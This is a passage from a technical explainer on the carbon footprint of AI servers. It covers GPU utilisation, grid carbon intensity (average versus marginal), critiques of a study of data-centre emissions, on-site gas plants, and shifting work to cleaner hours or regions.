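Duty cycle does not measure this gain, because a GPU can be busy all day with batches of 1 or 32. Low demand raises energy per unit of work by leaving GPUs idle for longer and by making batches smaller when they are working. The formula above accounts only for idle time, so the real gap between quiet and busy inference servers may be larger than 1.7.

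Operators can increase batch sizes only so far, because waiting to collect more requests delays the first ones and every request needs its own space in the GPU's memory. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the 94 GB H100 that Siavashi and colleagues used could not hold eight requests at once in any of their batching tests.

Raising utilisation isn't always the right goal. Services often store the results of processing a prompt so that the model doesn't have to process the same text again. In one comparison, this reduced the measured utilisation of the chip's computing units from about 97 to 9 per cent because the chip avoided most of the work.

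### Sharing capacity

Moving work onto fewer servers saves electricity only if the operator switches off the servers left over, puts them in a lower-power state or uses them for work that would otherwise need other machines. Four of the servers in the table, each at 20 per cent utilisation, draw 14.4 kW in total. One server at 80 per cent can do the same work while drawing 8.4 kW, but if the other three stay on and idle at 2 kW each, the total is still 14.4 kW.

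Two clusters with the same average utilisation can use different amounts of energy, as happened in the consolidation test by Lei and colleagues. They conclude that operators should not use a cluster's utilisation as a stand-in for its power draw.

Tencent instead filled the idle time between online requests with lower-priority jobs. Its system pauses these jobs within a millisecond when an online request arrives, and resumes them once the online service has been idle for long enough. The delay before the first token of an online answer rose by less than 5 per cent. Liu and colleagues calculate that the extra work would otherwise have needed 2,170 GPUs, equal to 27 per cent of the fleet.

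The energy saving is probably much smaller than the hardware saving. The shared GPUs spent 34.6 per cent of their time doing work that dedicated GPUs could have done in 27 per cent, partly because the lower-priority jobs had less memory. If idle power is a quarter of full power, and the GPUs draw full power during the extra work, sharing uses only about 4 per cent less electricity than running 2,170 dedicated GPUs at full load. Dedicated GPUs would also be idle some of the time, which would make the saving larger. Tencent also avoids the emissions from manufacturing the GPUs it no longer needs.

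### How Google corrected for differing duty cycles

Schneider and colleagues had to account for utilisation when they measured how much hardware improvements had reduced emissions per operation across generations of Google's TPUs, because the newer chips were also busier. The duty cycle of the TPU v6e was 47 per cent higher than that of the v4i, possibly because users had moved their work to the newer machines. A simple comparison would have attributed savings from this heavier use to the v6e's design.

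They corrected for this with propensity score weighting, which makes groups comparable by giving some observations more weight than others. Google had a reading for each machine every five minutes, and the researchers sorted these readings into bands by duty cycle. Within each band, they weighted each reading by the inverse of its generation's share of the readings. If 30 per cent of the readings in a band come from the v4 and 70 per cent from the v5p, each v4 reading gets a weight of 3.3 and each v5p reading a weight of 1.4. Both generations then count equally in every band, so their average duty cycles match.

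| Comparison | Fall in emissions per operation, raw | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| v6e against v4i | 74% | 66% |
| v5e against v4i | 14% | 14% |
| v5p against v4 | 24% | 16% |

The v6e appeared almost four times as efficient as the v4i without the correction, and about three times as efficient with it. The correction removed a third of the v5p's apparent improvement.

The weighting also shows that power responds weakly to utilisation. It lowered the v6e's computing speed relative to the v4i by 28 per cent but its relative power by only 6 per cent, as expected if much of a machine's power is fixed. The method matches only the time that chips spend in use, so differences in batch size and type of work between the generations may still affect the results.

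## The carbon intensity of grid electricity

A server's emissions depend on how much electricity it uses and on the carbon intensity of the grid. Published intensities for the same grid in the same year can differ by 30 per cent because publishers count different emissions and divide them by different amounts of electricity.

### How the average is calculated

A grid's average carbon intensity is the total emissions of its power stations divided by the electricity they generate:

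$$CI = \frac{\sum_j M_j}{\sum_j G_j}$$

Here $M_j$ is the emissions of power station $j$ over the year, in grams, and $G_j$ is its generation over the same period, in kilowatt-hours. Nuclear, wind, solar and hydroelectric plants add almost nothing to the numerator but their full output to the denominator.

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes these averages in a database called eGRID. EPA adds up each plant's emissions and generation by state, by three types of grid region and for the whole country. EPA's *eGRID Summary Tables 2023* (2025) give a national average of 767.2 pounds of CO2 per megawatt-hour, or 348 g/kWh. Including methane and nitrous oxide raises the average to 350 g CO2e/kWh.

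The fuel mix explains most of this number. Power stations in West Virginia, which get 86 per cent of their output from coal, emit 887 g of CO2 per kWh. Those in the New York City region, which run almost entirely on gas, emit 392 g. Coal plants therefore emit roughly 1,000 g/kWh and gas plants roughly 400 g. Coal supplied 16.1 per cent of American electricity in 2023 and gas 43.2 per cent, so a rough estimate is

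0.161 × 1,000 + 0.432 × 400 = 334 g/kWh

This is within 5 per cent of the official figure. The same sum is a quick way to check any intensity published with a fuel mix.

### Which emissions and which kilowatt-hours

Germany's Federal Environment Agency publishes several intensities side by side, showing how much each choice matters. The first three rows of the table below come from Icha and Lauf's *Entwicklung der spezifischen Treibhausgas-Emissionen des deutschen Strommix in den Jahren 1990-2025* (2026), and the fourth follows from their figures. The last row is a forecast from *Entwicklung der Emissionen der Stromerzeugung, 1990–2025* by the think tank Agora Energiewende.

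| What the German figure for 2025 covers | g/kWh |
|---|---|
| CO2 from burning fuel, per kWh available to final users | 344 |
| The same, with methane and nitrous oxide | 352 |
| The same, with upstream emissions | 406 |
| CO2 from burning fuel, with net imports added to the electricity | about 330 |
| Greenhouse gases per kWh of gross generation | 310 |

Upstream emissions come from extracting and transporting fuel and from building the power stations. They add 54 g/kWh, or 15 per cent, to the German figure. The percentage increase is much larger on a clean grid. EPA's rate for the power stations in Vermont, which run mostly on hydropower, biomass and wind, is 24 g CO2e/kWh, so an upstream addition half the size of Germany's would more than double it. A full life-cycle assessment should include these emissions, since it also counts those from the mining and manufacturing needed to make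 the server. An emissions inventory under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol normally reports them in Scope 3, separately from the emissions from generating the electricity.

The lowest figure in the table is low mainly because it divides emissions by gross generation, which includes electricity that power stations use themselves and electricity lost in the grid. Neither reaches a data centre, so a footprint based on metered consumption needs the higher figure.

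American figures also need a correction, because EPA's rates apply to electricity leaving the power station and the grid loses about 4.2 per cent of it. Dividing 350 g per kWh by 0.958 gives 365 g per kWh delivered. A large data centre connected to the high-voltage network probably causes smaller losses than the average customer. The main German figures already include grid losses, so they don't need this correction.

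Electricity trade also affects the calculated intensity. Germany imported 18 TWh more electricity than it exported in 2025. Including these net imports in the electricity total but not their emissions in the emissions total lowers the intensity by 14 g/kWh. Icha and Lauf leave the emissions out because international inventory rules assign them to the country where the power station stands. This avoids double counting between countries but treats net imports as carbon-free.

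Switzerland's figures include the emissions from generating imported electricity. According to *CO2-Gehalt des Strommix Schweiz bis 2050* (2026), the electricity that Swiss customers used in 2025 had an intensity of 90 g CO2e/kWh, and most of those emissions came from power stations in neighbouring countries. For a server's footprint, this approach is better in principle than counting only domestic power stations because it reflects the electricity the server uses, but it requires data on where each import came from.

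### Country, state or grid region

In big countries, the carbon intensity of regional grids can differ greatly from the national average. The American average is 350 g CO2e/kWh, but grid regions on the mainland range from 110 g in upstate New York to 637 g in a region centred on eastern Wisconsin, and the figure for Puerto Rico's island grid is 702 g.

State averages vary even more, from 24 g in Vermont to 893 g in West Virginia, but they can mislead because they cover the electricity generated in a state, not the electricity used there. Virginia's average is 245 g, so an analyst who used state averages would assign a data centre in West Virginia more than three times the emissions of an identical one in Virginia. Both states belong mostly to the same grid area, PJM, whose operator runs their power stations as one system. An average for the whole grid area is therefore a better choice for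 both.

### Annual and hourly averages

An annual average also hides changes during the day. Suppose a grid generates 60 GWh an hour at 400 g/kWh during the busy half of each day, and 40 GWh an hour at 300 g/kWh during the quiet half. Dividing total emissions by total generation gives an annual average of 360 g/kWh.

That average gives more weight to the busy hours, because the grid generates more electricity in them. A server that draws constant power uses the same amount in every hour, so its electricity has an intensity of 350 g. The intensity is 375 g for a server that uses three-quarters of its electricity during the busy half of the day. In this example, the annual average is 3 per cent too high for the first server and 4 per cent too low for the second.

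The error grows where carbon intensity varies more, such as on a grid with a lot of solar power at midday and gas in the evening. Even a server with a constant load needs more cooling on hot afternoons, so the building's demand can follow the weather. Hourly intensity figures avoid these errors, but only if the analyst also has hourly readings of the building's electricity use.

### The same electricity on different grids

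An eight-GPU server that averages 4 kW, close to the national average that Smith and colleagues model, uses about 40,000 kWh a year in a building with a PUE of 1.145. The table shows the emissions from that electricity on several grids.

| Power supply | Year of data | Intensity (g/kWh) | Emissions a year (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont's power stations | 2023 | 24 | 1.0 |
| France | 2024 | 44 | 1.8 |
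| Switzerland, with imports | 2025 | 90 | 3.6 |
| United States | 2024 | 341 | 13.6 |
| Germany | 2025 | 352 | 14.1 |
| China | 2022 | 537 | 21.5 |
| West Virginia's power stations | 2023 | 893 | 35.7 |

The French figure comes from Statista's *Entwicklung des Emissionsfaktors der Stromerzeugung in Deutschland und Frankreich* (2025), a chart of data from the think tank Ember. The US figure comes from the 2024 edition of eGRID, which the Cornerstone Sustainability Data Initiative published and Climatiq's *Emission Factor* (2026) reproduces. The Chinese figure is the national average from the country's environment ministry and covers only CO2. The rows for Vermont and West Virginia illustrate very clean and coal-heavy supplies. They do not represent the electricity a data centre in either state would draw from the wider grid.

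The same server causes about 12 times the emissions on China's grid as on France's. Small differences in the table mean little, since the sources cover different years and gases. Germany's grid appears slightly more carbon-intensive than that of the United States, but accounting for grid losses of 4.2 per cent would raise the American figure to 356 g, above Germany's.

### Do data centres sit on dirtier grids?

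Large data centres cluster in a few places, so a national average carbon intensity could be inaccurate for them as a group. A Harvard-led team tested this by identifying 403 hyperscale data centres, the largest class, and linking each to the power plants in its grid area. The study covers May 2024 to April 2025, and its results changed considerably between versions.

The early version of the study by Guidi, Dominici and colleagues was titled *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026), a revised preprint, followed in June 2026. *Nature Sustainability* published the final study that November, and Borenstein and McDermott reported its totals for the Associated Press in *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution* (2026).

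| Version | Electricity | CO2 | Intensity | Compared with the US average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early preprint | 93.7 TWh | over 52 Mt | about 560 g/kWh | 52% above |
| June 2026 preprint | 82 TWh | 45 Mt | 545 g/kWh | 48% above |
| *Nature Sustainability*, November 2026 | 82 TWh | 25.7 Mt | about 313 g/kWh | about 10% below |

The last comparison uses EPA's 2023 average of 348 g of CO2 per kWh. The two preprints used a slightly higher national average of about 370 g, and the published result would be 15 per cent below that figure.

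#### Estimating the load

The researchers had no electricity bills or meter readings. They started from the capacity of each site, meaning the most power its electrical equipment can deliver, with cooling included. A commercial database, Baxtel, listed this for 397 sites. For the other six, a statistical model estimated it from the building's floor area, climate and grid area. Capacity averaged 39.9 MW, and the central estimate assumes that sites drew 58 per cent of it on average:

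403 × 39.9 MW × 8,760 h × 0.58 ≈ 82 million MWh, or 82 TWh

The early version used 66.3 per cent, which came from Berkeley Lab's parameters for conventional servers. These servers spend 48.8 per cent of their hours at full load and draw 34.2 per cent of full power the rest of the time. In the June version, Guidi and colleagues argue that 66.3 per cent is too high for a whole site, because operators build in spare capacity for hot days, faults and future growth. They chose 58 per cent because it agrees with one model of data centre power use and with their own rough check using typical PUEs. This change accounts for nearly all of the fall in their estimate from 93.7 to 82 TWh.

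The load factor is still an assumption. Values from 48 to 70 per cent give totals of 68 to 99 TWh, and the upper end may better suit sites full of AI servers. The study uses the same load factor for every site, so changing it scales electricity and emissions equally and leaves the carbon intensity unchanged.

#### Assigning the power plants

Guidi and colleagues placed each site in a balancing authority, an area in which one operator keeps supply and demand equal. They divided the site's electricity among all the plants in that area in proportion to annual generation. They therefore treated a plant that generates 10 per cent of the area's electricity as supplying 10 per cent of the site's.

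This method gives the average intensity of existing supply, not the effect of adding a data centre, and it excludes clean energy that operators buy under contract. It also treats each area as self-contained, although neighbouring areas trade electricity. The plant data are from 2023, slightly before the study period, but the mismatch is not a serious problem because using 2022 data would raise the emissions estimate by only 3 per cent.

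#### Why the estimate fell

The total fell from 45 to 25.7 million tonnes while electricity use stayed at 82 TWh and the fuel mix did not change, so the emission rates must have changed. Dominici (2026), in *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI*, her own account of the published study, gives 54 per cent fossil fuels, with 38 per cent from gas and 15 per cent from coal. These shares match the June version. Dominici does not explain the lower total.

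The June version probably divided emissions by the output of fuel-burning plants alone, which leaves out nuclear, wind, solar and hydroelectric power. It calls its rate for PJM, about 535 g/kWh, a "combustion" intensity. EPA's averages for the three regions that PJM mostly overlaps are only 269 to 413 g/kWh. The June rate for Wyoming, 1,035 g/kWh, is higher than the average for West Virginia, where coal supplies 86 per cent of generation.

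The fuel mix supports the same conclusion. At rough rates of 1,000 g/kWh for coal and 400 g/kWh for gas, the study's own fuel shares give about 305 g/kWh, which is close to the published 313 g and far below the June figure of 545 g. In PJM, fossil fuels supply 60 per cent of the electricity. Multiplying 535 g by 0.60 gives 321 g, almost exactly the result calculated from PJM's coal and gas shares.

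If this explanation is right, both preprints compared fuel-burning plants near data centres with all power plants nationwide, which would make almost any location look dirty. The share of the sites' demand in areas dirtier than the national average was about 90 per cent in the June version and, according to Dominici, is about a quarter in the published version.

The published result therefore does not support the claim that large American data centres use unusually dirty electricity. A second study, by the emLab research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, does not support it either. It found that past shifts in data centre locations made the centres' carbon emissions 4 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. It attributes about 97 per cent of the growth in emissions projected between 2024 and 2030 to greater electricity use and 3 per cent to changes in location.

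Neither result is a good guide to the carbon intensity of a particular site. Dominici reports that electricity in Wyoming carried more than twice as much carbon per unit as electricity in Oregon. The Harvard study also does not separate AI servers from other equipment. EPA's data may miss generators that supply a data centre directly, so a site that runs on its own gas turbines could have a higher intensity than the study's method would indicate. The national average is a reasonable starting point for an American server in an unknown location, but a regional figure is much better once the location is known.

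### When the grid changes during a server's life

Many footprint estimates use the latest annual grid intensity for every year of a server's service life. This overstates emissions if the grid gets cleaner and understates them if it gets dirtier. The central formula avoids both errors by multiplying each year's electricity use by that year's intensity and summing the results.

The table shows how much difference this makes in Germany. It applies the grid intensities from Icha and Lauf to a server that used 40,000 kWh a year from 2020 to 2025. These intensities include methane and nitrous oxide but not upstream emissions.

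| Year | Intensity (g CO2e/kWh) | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 373 | 14.9 |
| 2021 | 414 | 16.6 |
| 2022 | 441 | 17.6 |
| 2023 | 387 | 15.5 |
| 2024 | 361 | 14.4 |
| 2025 | 352 | 14.1 |
| Total | | 93.1 |

Using the 2020 intensity for all six years would give 89.5 tonnes, which is 4 per cent too low. The 2022 intensity would give 105.8 tonnes, which is 14 per cent too high, and the 2025 intensity would give 84.5 tonnes, which is 9 per cent too low.

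The carbon intensity of German grid electricity rose in 2021 and 2022, after falling by more than half between 1990 and 2020. In 2021, economic recovery and weak winds led Germany to burn more coal. In 2022, the gas crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine raised the intensity further, and Germany also exported more electricity to France while many French nuclear plants were out of service. Icha and Lauf warn that the decline since 2023 may not last.

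For future years, the analyst needs a projection. If electricity use stays constant and intensity falls by a fixed fraction $r$ each year, the sum becomes

$$E = \frac{W \times CI_1}{1000} \times \frac{1-(1-r)^L}{r}$$

where $W$ is the electricity that the server and its share of the building use each year, in kWh, and $CI_1$ is the intensity in the first year. With a fall of 5 per cent a year over five years, the second fraction is 4.52 instead of 5. A server that uses 40,000 kWh a year and starts at 350 g/kWh would emit 63.3 tonnes, while holding the first year's intensity constant would give 70 tonnes, about 11 per cent too much. If intensity instead rose by 5 per cent a year, the constant figure would be about 10 per cent too low.

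A smooth projection of carbon intensity is least reliable, in percentage terms, on a very clean grid. Switzerland's intensity fell from more than 180 g/kWh in the mid-2010s to 57 g/kWh in 2024, then rose to 90 g/kWh in 2025. Using the 2024 figure for 2025 would have underestimated that year's emissions by 37 per cent, although the error for a server that used 40,000 kWh that year would be only 1.3 tonnes.

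Agencies also publish recorded figures late and revise them afterwards. EPA's *Detailed Data* (2025) shows that the agency first released its 2023 figures in January 2025 and had revised them twice by June. Germany's Federal Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt) put the country's 2024 intensity at 363 g of CO2 per kWh in *Strom- und Wärmeversorgung in Zahlen* and has since revised the figure to 353 g. A footprint for a server still in use should therefore label each year's carbon intensity as final, provisional or projected, so that later users can replace the estimates.

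## Average and marginal emissions

An average carbon intensity divides a grid's past emissions among its customers. It shows how much of the total to assign to a server, but not how much lower the total would be without the server. That depends on marginal emissions, the change in total emissions caused by using one more kilowatt-hour.

### A grid with mostly nuclear and hydropower

Suppose a grid generates 10,000 MW, of which 9,000 MW comes from nuclear and hydropower and 1,000 MW from gas plants that emit 400 g/kWh. A company then switches on a 100 MW data centre. The nuclear plants are already at full output and the dams have no water to spare, so the gas plants generate the extra power.

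| In one hour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from gas | 1,000 MWh | 1,100 MWh |
| Total emissions | 400 t | 440 t |
| Average intensity | 40 g/kWh | 43.6 g/kWh |
| Data centre's share, by the average | none | 4.4 t |
| Other customers' share | 400 t | 435.6 t |

The data centre adds 40 tonnes of emissions an hour, but using the average intensity attributes only 4.4 tonnes to it. The other 35.6 tonnes are attributed to customers whose consumption has not changed. For an eight-GPU server that uses 40,000 kWh a year, the average intensity gives 1.7 tonnes a year and the marginal intensity gives 16.

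### Short-run marginal intensity

The short-run marginal intensity takes the existing power stations as fixed and depends on which of them respond to a change in demand. If $M(D)$ is the grid's emissions in grams at a demand of $D$ kilowatt-hours, and $\Delta$ is the extra demand, then

$$CI_{\text{marginal}} = \frac{M(D+\Delta) - M(D)}{\Delta}$$

Grid operators generally use the cheapest available plants first, so the next-cheapest plant meets extra demand. This is often a gas or coal plant, because nuclear, wind and solar plants cost little to run and usually generate all they can. When a grid has more wind or solar power than it can use, the marginal intensity can fall to zero. It can also differ between two places on the same grid if a full transmission line keeps a cheap plant from supplying one of them.

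Analysts can estimate marginal intensity statistically from past changes in demand and emissions, or by simulating the grid with and without the extra load. The grid operator PJM publishes an estimate for each point on its network every five minutes. Marginal intensity can't be measured directly, because meters can't record what each plant would have generated if the load had been different.

Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, simulated PJM's fossil-fuel plants for every hour of 2025, using each plant's measured emission rate and an estimate of its running costs. In the simulation, a new load of 100 MW, held constant through January, caused about 48,000 tonnes of CO2, compared with about 26,000 tonnes when calculated from the regional average. The monthly underestimate from using the average ranged from 47 per cent of the emissions in January to 59 per cent in April.

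The simulation leaves out transmission limits and probably overstates coal's role. Coal is the marginal fuel in 45 to 49 per cent of the simulated hours, but in PJM's estimates for Ashburn, Virginia, the marginal emissions rate is at coal's level only 21 to 28 per cent of the time.

| PJM, 2025 (g CO2/kWh) | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Average intensity | 350 | 360 |
| Marginal intensity, simulated | 650 | 690 |
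| Marginal intensity, from PJM's estimates | about 500 | about 560 |

The last row is a rough calculation from Shi and Yan's breakdown of PJM's estimates. It assumes 380 g/kWh when the marginal rate is at gas level, 600 g/kWh when it is between gas and coal, 900 g/kWh when it is at coal level and zero when it is negative. Under these assumptions, the gap between average and marginal intensity is smaller than in the simulation but still large.

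A large load can also exhaust the spare capacity of the marginal plant. In one simulated hour, a coal unit that emitted 960 g/kWh could supply only 47.5 MW of an extra 100 MW. A gas plant that emitted 400 g/kWh supplied the rest, so emissions from the extra load averaged about 660 g/kWh. For a 1,000 MW increase, the marginal rate before the increase was wrong by more than 10 per cent in most hours of every month except July.

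These hourly errors matter less for a load that runs all year, because many of them cancel out. In *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids*, Cote and Sun (2025) simulated the grid of the western United States and added a 200 MW load at 1,000 randomly chosen combinations of place and hour. The total increase in emissions was 14 per cent higher than the marginal rates predicted.

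### Long-run marginal intensity

Over several years, extra demand can change which plants companies build and which they keep open. The long-run marginal intensity includes these changes. In the example grid, developers might meet 60 per cent of the data centre's demand with new wind farms and 40 per cent with gas, which would give a long-run intensity of 160 g/kWh. If a utility instead kept an old coal plant open to supply the data centre, the long-run intensity would be about 1,000 g/kWh.

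The usual tool is a planning model that finds the cheapest set of plants and transmission lines for a forecast level of demand. The analyst runs it with and without the new load and compares the emissions. *Impact of Data Center Load on Co-Optimized Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning* (Wan and Li, 2026) compares costs and investment in this way for a grid with a peak demand of about 2,900 MW. Adding 500 MW of data centres changed the cheapest plan from reinforcing a transmission line to building a 400 MW gas plant.

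Nobody can observe the long-run intensity either, and it is more uncertain because it depends on future fuel prices, policies and construction. Evolved Energy Research modelled 100 scenarios for the United States, in which data-centre emissions in 2040 ranged from about today's level to more than 2.5 times as high. *Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers* (2025), a planning study of PJM, projects that the grid's emissions will fall as companies build renewables. By contrast, a Union of Concerned Scientists report, cited in Sierra Club's *The Hidden AI Carbon Emissions That Aren’t Being Counted*, found that fossil fuels, mainly gas, would meet most new AI demand under current policies.

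One server is too small to change a utility's plans, but a campus of thousands may be large enough to do so. An analyst can estimate the whole campus's effect on emissions per kilowatt-hour and apply that rate to each server.

### The case for averages

Unlike average footprints, marginal footprints usually do not add up to the grid's actual emissions. If every customer on the example grid used the marginal intensity, their footprints would total 4,040 tonnes an hour, although the grid emits only 440. Cote and Sun found the same problem in their western grid, where the average intensity was 202 g/kWh and the marginal intensity 672. Applying the marginal intensity to all consumption gave 419 million tonnes a year, more than three times the 126 million that the power stations emitted.

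They made the accounts add up for the grid as a whole by giving negative totals to most types of power station and to the transmission network. Hydropower, for example, received a credit of 53 million tonnes. The customers' footprints were still more than three times too large.

Another argument, based on fairness, is that an old factory is as responsible for the last unit of gas power as a new data centre, because the gas plants would reduce their output in the same way if either closed. Applying the marginal rate only to the data centre treats older customers as having a prior claim to the nuclear and hydropower.

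Averages are also easier to check, because anyone can recalculate them from public data on generation and emissions. Wiesner and Kao (2025) argue in *Moving Beyond Marginal Carbon Intensity* that marginal figures rely on often opaque models and can vary widely with modelling choices. Electricity Maps, a large provider of carbon data, has stopped supporting its marginal signal for similar reasons.

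### The case for marginal factors

Average carbon intensity can be misleading when a company is deciding where to put a data centre. Suppose the company can choose either the nuclear and hydro grid or one that runs entirely on gas at 400 g/kWh. In the short run the choice makes no difference to emissions, because gas plants supply the extra power on both grids. A calculation using average intensities would instead show emissions of 4.4 tonnes an hour on the first grid and 40 tonnes on the second.

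For this reason, the Greenhouse Gas Protocol recommends marginal rates for judging actions that change electricity use, according to Bernhard and Yardimci (2026), in *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time*. Several studies show how a different signal can change which site or hour looks best:

- **Where to run work.** Shi and Yan cite a test by Gorka and colleagues in which data centres shifted their load using different signals. Only marginal rates reduced total emissions. Shifting by averages left the total about the same or slightly higher, and moved about 1 per cent of the accounted emissions onto other customers.
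- **Which month is cleaner.** In PJM, average intensity fell from about 350 g/kWh in January 2025 to 270–300 g in spring. Shi and Yan's results imply a marginal intensity in April at least as high as January's, so moving work from January to April would improve the reported figure without reducing emissions.
- **Which site is cleaner.** Idaho and the Pacific Northwest belong to the same electricity market, so a market-wide average would treat them alike. In Cote and Sun's simulation, the marginal intensity was about 90 g/kWh in the Northwest and Montana and about 710 g in a group of mountain states that includes Idaho.

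Electricity prices are a poor substitute for either average or marginal emissions signals. When Cote and Sun let data centres shift work according to electricity prices, work moved from Los Angeles and Reno to Salt Lake City and Denver, where coal power was cheap, and total emissions rose.

Marginal rates are harder to act on because they change quickly. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Potential of Carbon-Aware Execution for Scientific Workflows* (2025) found that average intensity followed a similar daily pattern on two days a week apart, but marginal intensity did not. At Ashburn, consecutive five-minute estimates fell into the same emissions band less than half the time. A job that lasts several hours therefore needs a forecast. *Let's Wait Awhile* (2021), an early study of delaying cloud computing work, used averages because it considered marginal data too uncertain. Google's load-shifting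 system also used averages.

Average intensity is better for reporting a server's footprint, and marginal intensity is better for deciding where or when to run it. Choosing a new site requires a long-run marginal estimate because the site will operate for many years, while deciding whether to delay a job by a few hours requires a short-run one. Shi and Yan recommend that data centres report both their average-based footprint and the emissions they cause. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol plans to publish revised rules for purchased electricity in 2028 and will keep the location-based method.

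### New demand and old coal plants

A large training cluster runs day and night, so its short-run effect on emissions depends on which plants are marginal throughout the year. *AI Data Centers and Power System Sustainability* (2026) notes that marginal plants typically burn gas or coal in most electricity markets, and that sustained growth in data centres can also affect when old plants retire.

Rhodium Group estimates that American coal generation rose by 13 per cent in 2025 (Energy Connects, *Data Centers and Coal Helped Drive Up US Emissions in 2025*, 2026). Data centres, cryptocurrency mining and a colder winter all raised electricity demand that year, so the increase does not measure how much coal generation data centres caused. To attribute a coal plant's delayed retirement to data centres, an analyst would have to show that the plant would otherwise have closed.

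### Gas plants on site

The choice between average and marginal intensity matters much less for a data centre that runs entirely on its own gas plant, because the data centre causes all of the plant's emissions. The type of plant matters more, because a combined-cycle plant uses its turbine's hot exhaust to generate more electricity from the same fuel, while a simple-cycle plant releases the exhaust unused.

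| Power supply | Intensity (g CO2e/kWh) | Emissions from 40,000 kWh (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle gas turbine | about 600 | 24 |
| Gas engine | about 445 | 18 |
| Combined-cycle gas plant | about 390 | 16 |
| US grid average, 2024 | 341 | 13.6 |

*The Power Behind AI* (Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues, 2026), a report by the campaign group Environmental Integrity Project, found 74 gas plants planned for American data centres, with a combined capacity of 143 GW. It estimated that these could emit 662 million short tons (about 600 million tonnes) of greenhouse gases a year.

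That total is close to an upper limit. Where a plant had permit documents, Bird and colleagues generally used the emissions from running at the maximum allowed. They assumed the other plants would run at full output all year and, unless the developer had announced otherwise, use simple-cycle turbines. As of April 2026, developers had not applied for permits for 43 projects, which account for 58 per cent of the total, and only four projects were under construction.

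Plants with 143 GW of capacity would generate about 1,250 TWh a year if they ran constantly at full output. That is nearly twice the 649 TWh that Smith and colleagues project for all American data centres in 2030, although some of the plants would open after that year. Sites without a grid connection also need spare turbines for breakdowns and maintenance, so their plants would not all run at full output at once.

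*Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026) gives a lower estimate of 318 million tonnes of CO2 a year for 99 proposed plants, assuming industry-standard running rates. *TT#15* (Nelder, 2026) puts the capacity covered by that estimate at 126 GW. The estimate assumes more realistic running times, but it still includes every proposed plant, and some proposals are duplicates or unlikely to be built.

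Nelder also says the 662 million tons equal 45 per cent of the American power industry's emissions. That percentage comes from dividing short tons by metric tonnes, and the correct figure is about 40 per cent.

Nelder's article opens with an image from a 2026 paper by Will Alpine and colleagues in *npj Climate Action*, but the 662 million figure does not come from that paper. Alpine and colleagues studied AI's effects on the energy industry and found that using AI to find and extract oil and gas enables more emissions than using it for renewable energy avoids, according to Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables*. Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions* (2026) reports that the net increase appeared under a range of scenarios. The calculation excludes the electricity that data centres use, according to *Artificial intelligence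 may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions*, so it does not estimate a server's use-phase emissions.

### Moving work to cleaner hours

Operators can reduce emissions by delaying work until the marginal intensity is lower, but idle power limits the saving. Suppose a server draws 8 kW when working and 2 kW when idle, and the marginal intensity is 500 g/kWh for half the day and 300 g/kWh for the other half.

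| Arrangement | Emissions per day | Change |
|---|---|---|
| One server works 12 hours, split evenly between the two halves | 48.0 kg | |
| The same work, all in the cleaner half | 40.8 kg | −15% |
| One server works 24 hours | 76.8 kg | |
| Two servers do the same work in the cleaner half and idle in the other | 81.6 kg | +6% |
| Two servers do the same work in the cleaner half and are off in the other | 57.6 kg | −25% |

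If the half-used server drew no power when idle, moving its work would cut emissions by 25 per cent instead of 15. A fully used server has no free hours, so the operator needs a second machine to move its work. If both servers idle for the rest of the day, emissions rise. With these power figures, adding the second server would cut emissions only if the cleaner hours had less than half the carbon intensity of the others, even before counting the emissions from making it. Both machines, which are expensive, would also be unused for half of every day.

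Training servers seldom have free hours to move work into, and online requests cannot be delayed. Batch inference is easier to reschedule because it can run on inference servers when demand is low.

Online requests can move between places instead. In a paper from the AI routing company Solyx AI, Bernhard and Yardimci sent live requests to GPUs in Arizona and Virginia for about 48 hours. Favouring the site with the lower marginal emissions rate cut emissions by 1.45 per cent compared with the company's normal routing, but raised the 95th-percentile delay by 11.7 per cent. Such a short test on one pair of sites shows that the method works, but not how much it usually cuts emissions.

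They also modelled a year of requests across 19 American regions. A mild preference for cleaner regions cut emissions by about 23 per cent, and stronger policies cut them by 34 to 51 per cent. These are upper limits because the model used past marginal rates instead of forecasts. Before restrictions on moving users' sessions were applied, about 60 per cent of the strongest policy's reduction came from choosing regions with low yearly rates, and the rest came from responding to hourly changes.

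Spreading requests across many sites can waste energy. In Bernhard and Yardimci's tests, an H100 used about 32 times as much energy per output token when lightly loaded (3.37 joules) as when full (0.104 joules). Sending a few requests to an almost empty GPU on a cleaner grid could therefore increase emissions.

Cote and Sun modelled data centres that could move up to a fifth of their load between hours of the same day or between sites. The actual emissions savings were 86 to 92 per cent of those predicted from marginal emission rates. Eight sites across the West had 2.7 times the load of three sites in California but saved 3.3 times as much, because the grids differed more across the wider area. Doubling the size of the data centres raised savings by only 71 to 79 per cent.

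Moving work can also wear out hardware sooner if it concentrates load on a few machines. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Aging-Aware Online Distributed Scheduling for Lifecycle Carbon Reduction in Geo-Distributed Data Centers*, included this wear in a simulation and reduced combined operating and manufacturing emissions by up to 13 per cent. The result depends on their assumption that servers age exponentially faster as utilisation rises.

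Wiesner and Kao propose using the amount of surplus power on the grid, instead of marginal intensity, to decide when to run flexible work. In their example, a coal plant that is slow to adjust its output generates more power early in the morning than the grid needs. The marginal intensity is high at that time, even though a data centre could use the surplus without adding emissions. An operator who knew the amount of surplus power could also see how much work it could add before another plant had to start.

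## Renewable supply and how purchases are counted

Operators can buy renewable power instead of moving work. A purchase can bring a server's reported emissions close to zero even though the server draws the same electricity from the same grid. Whether total emissions fall depends on what the purchase pays for.

### Contracts and certificates

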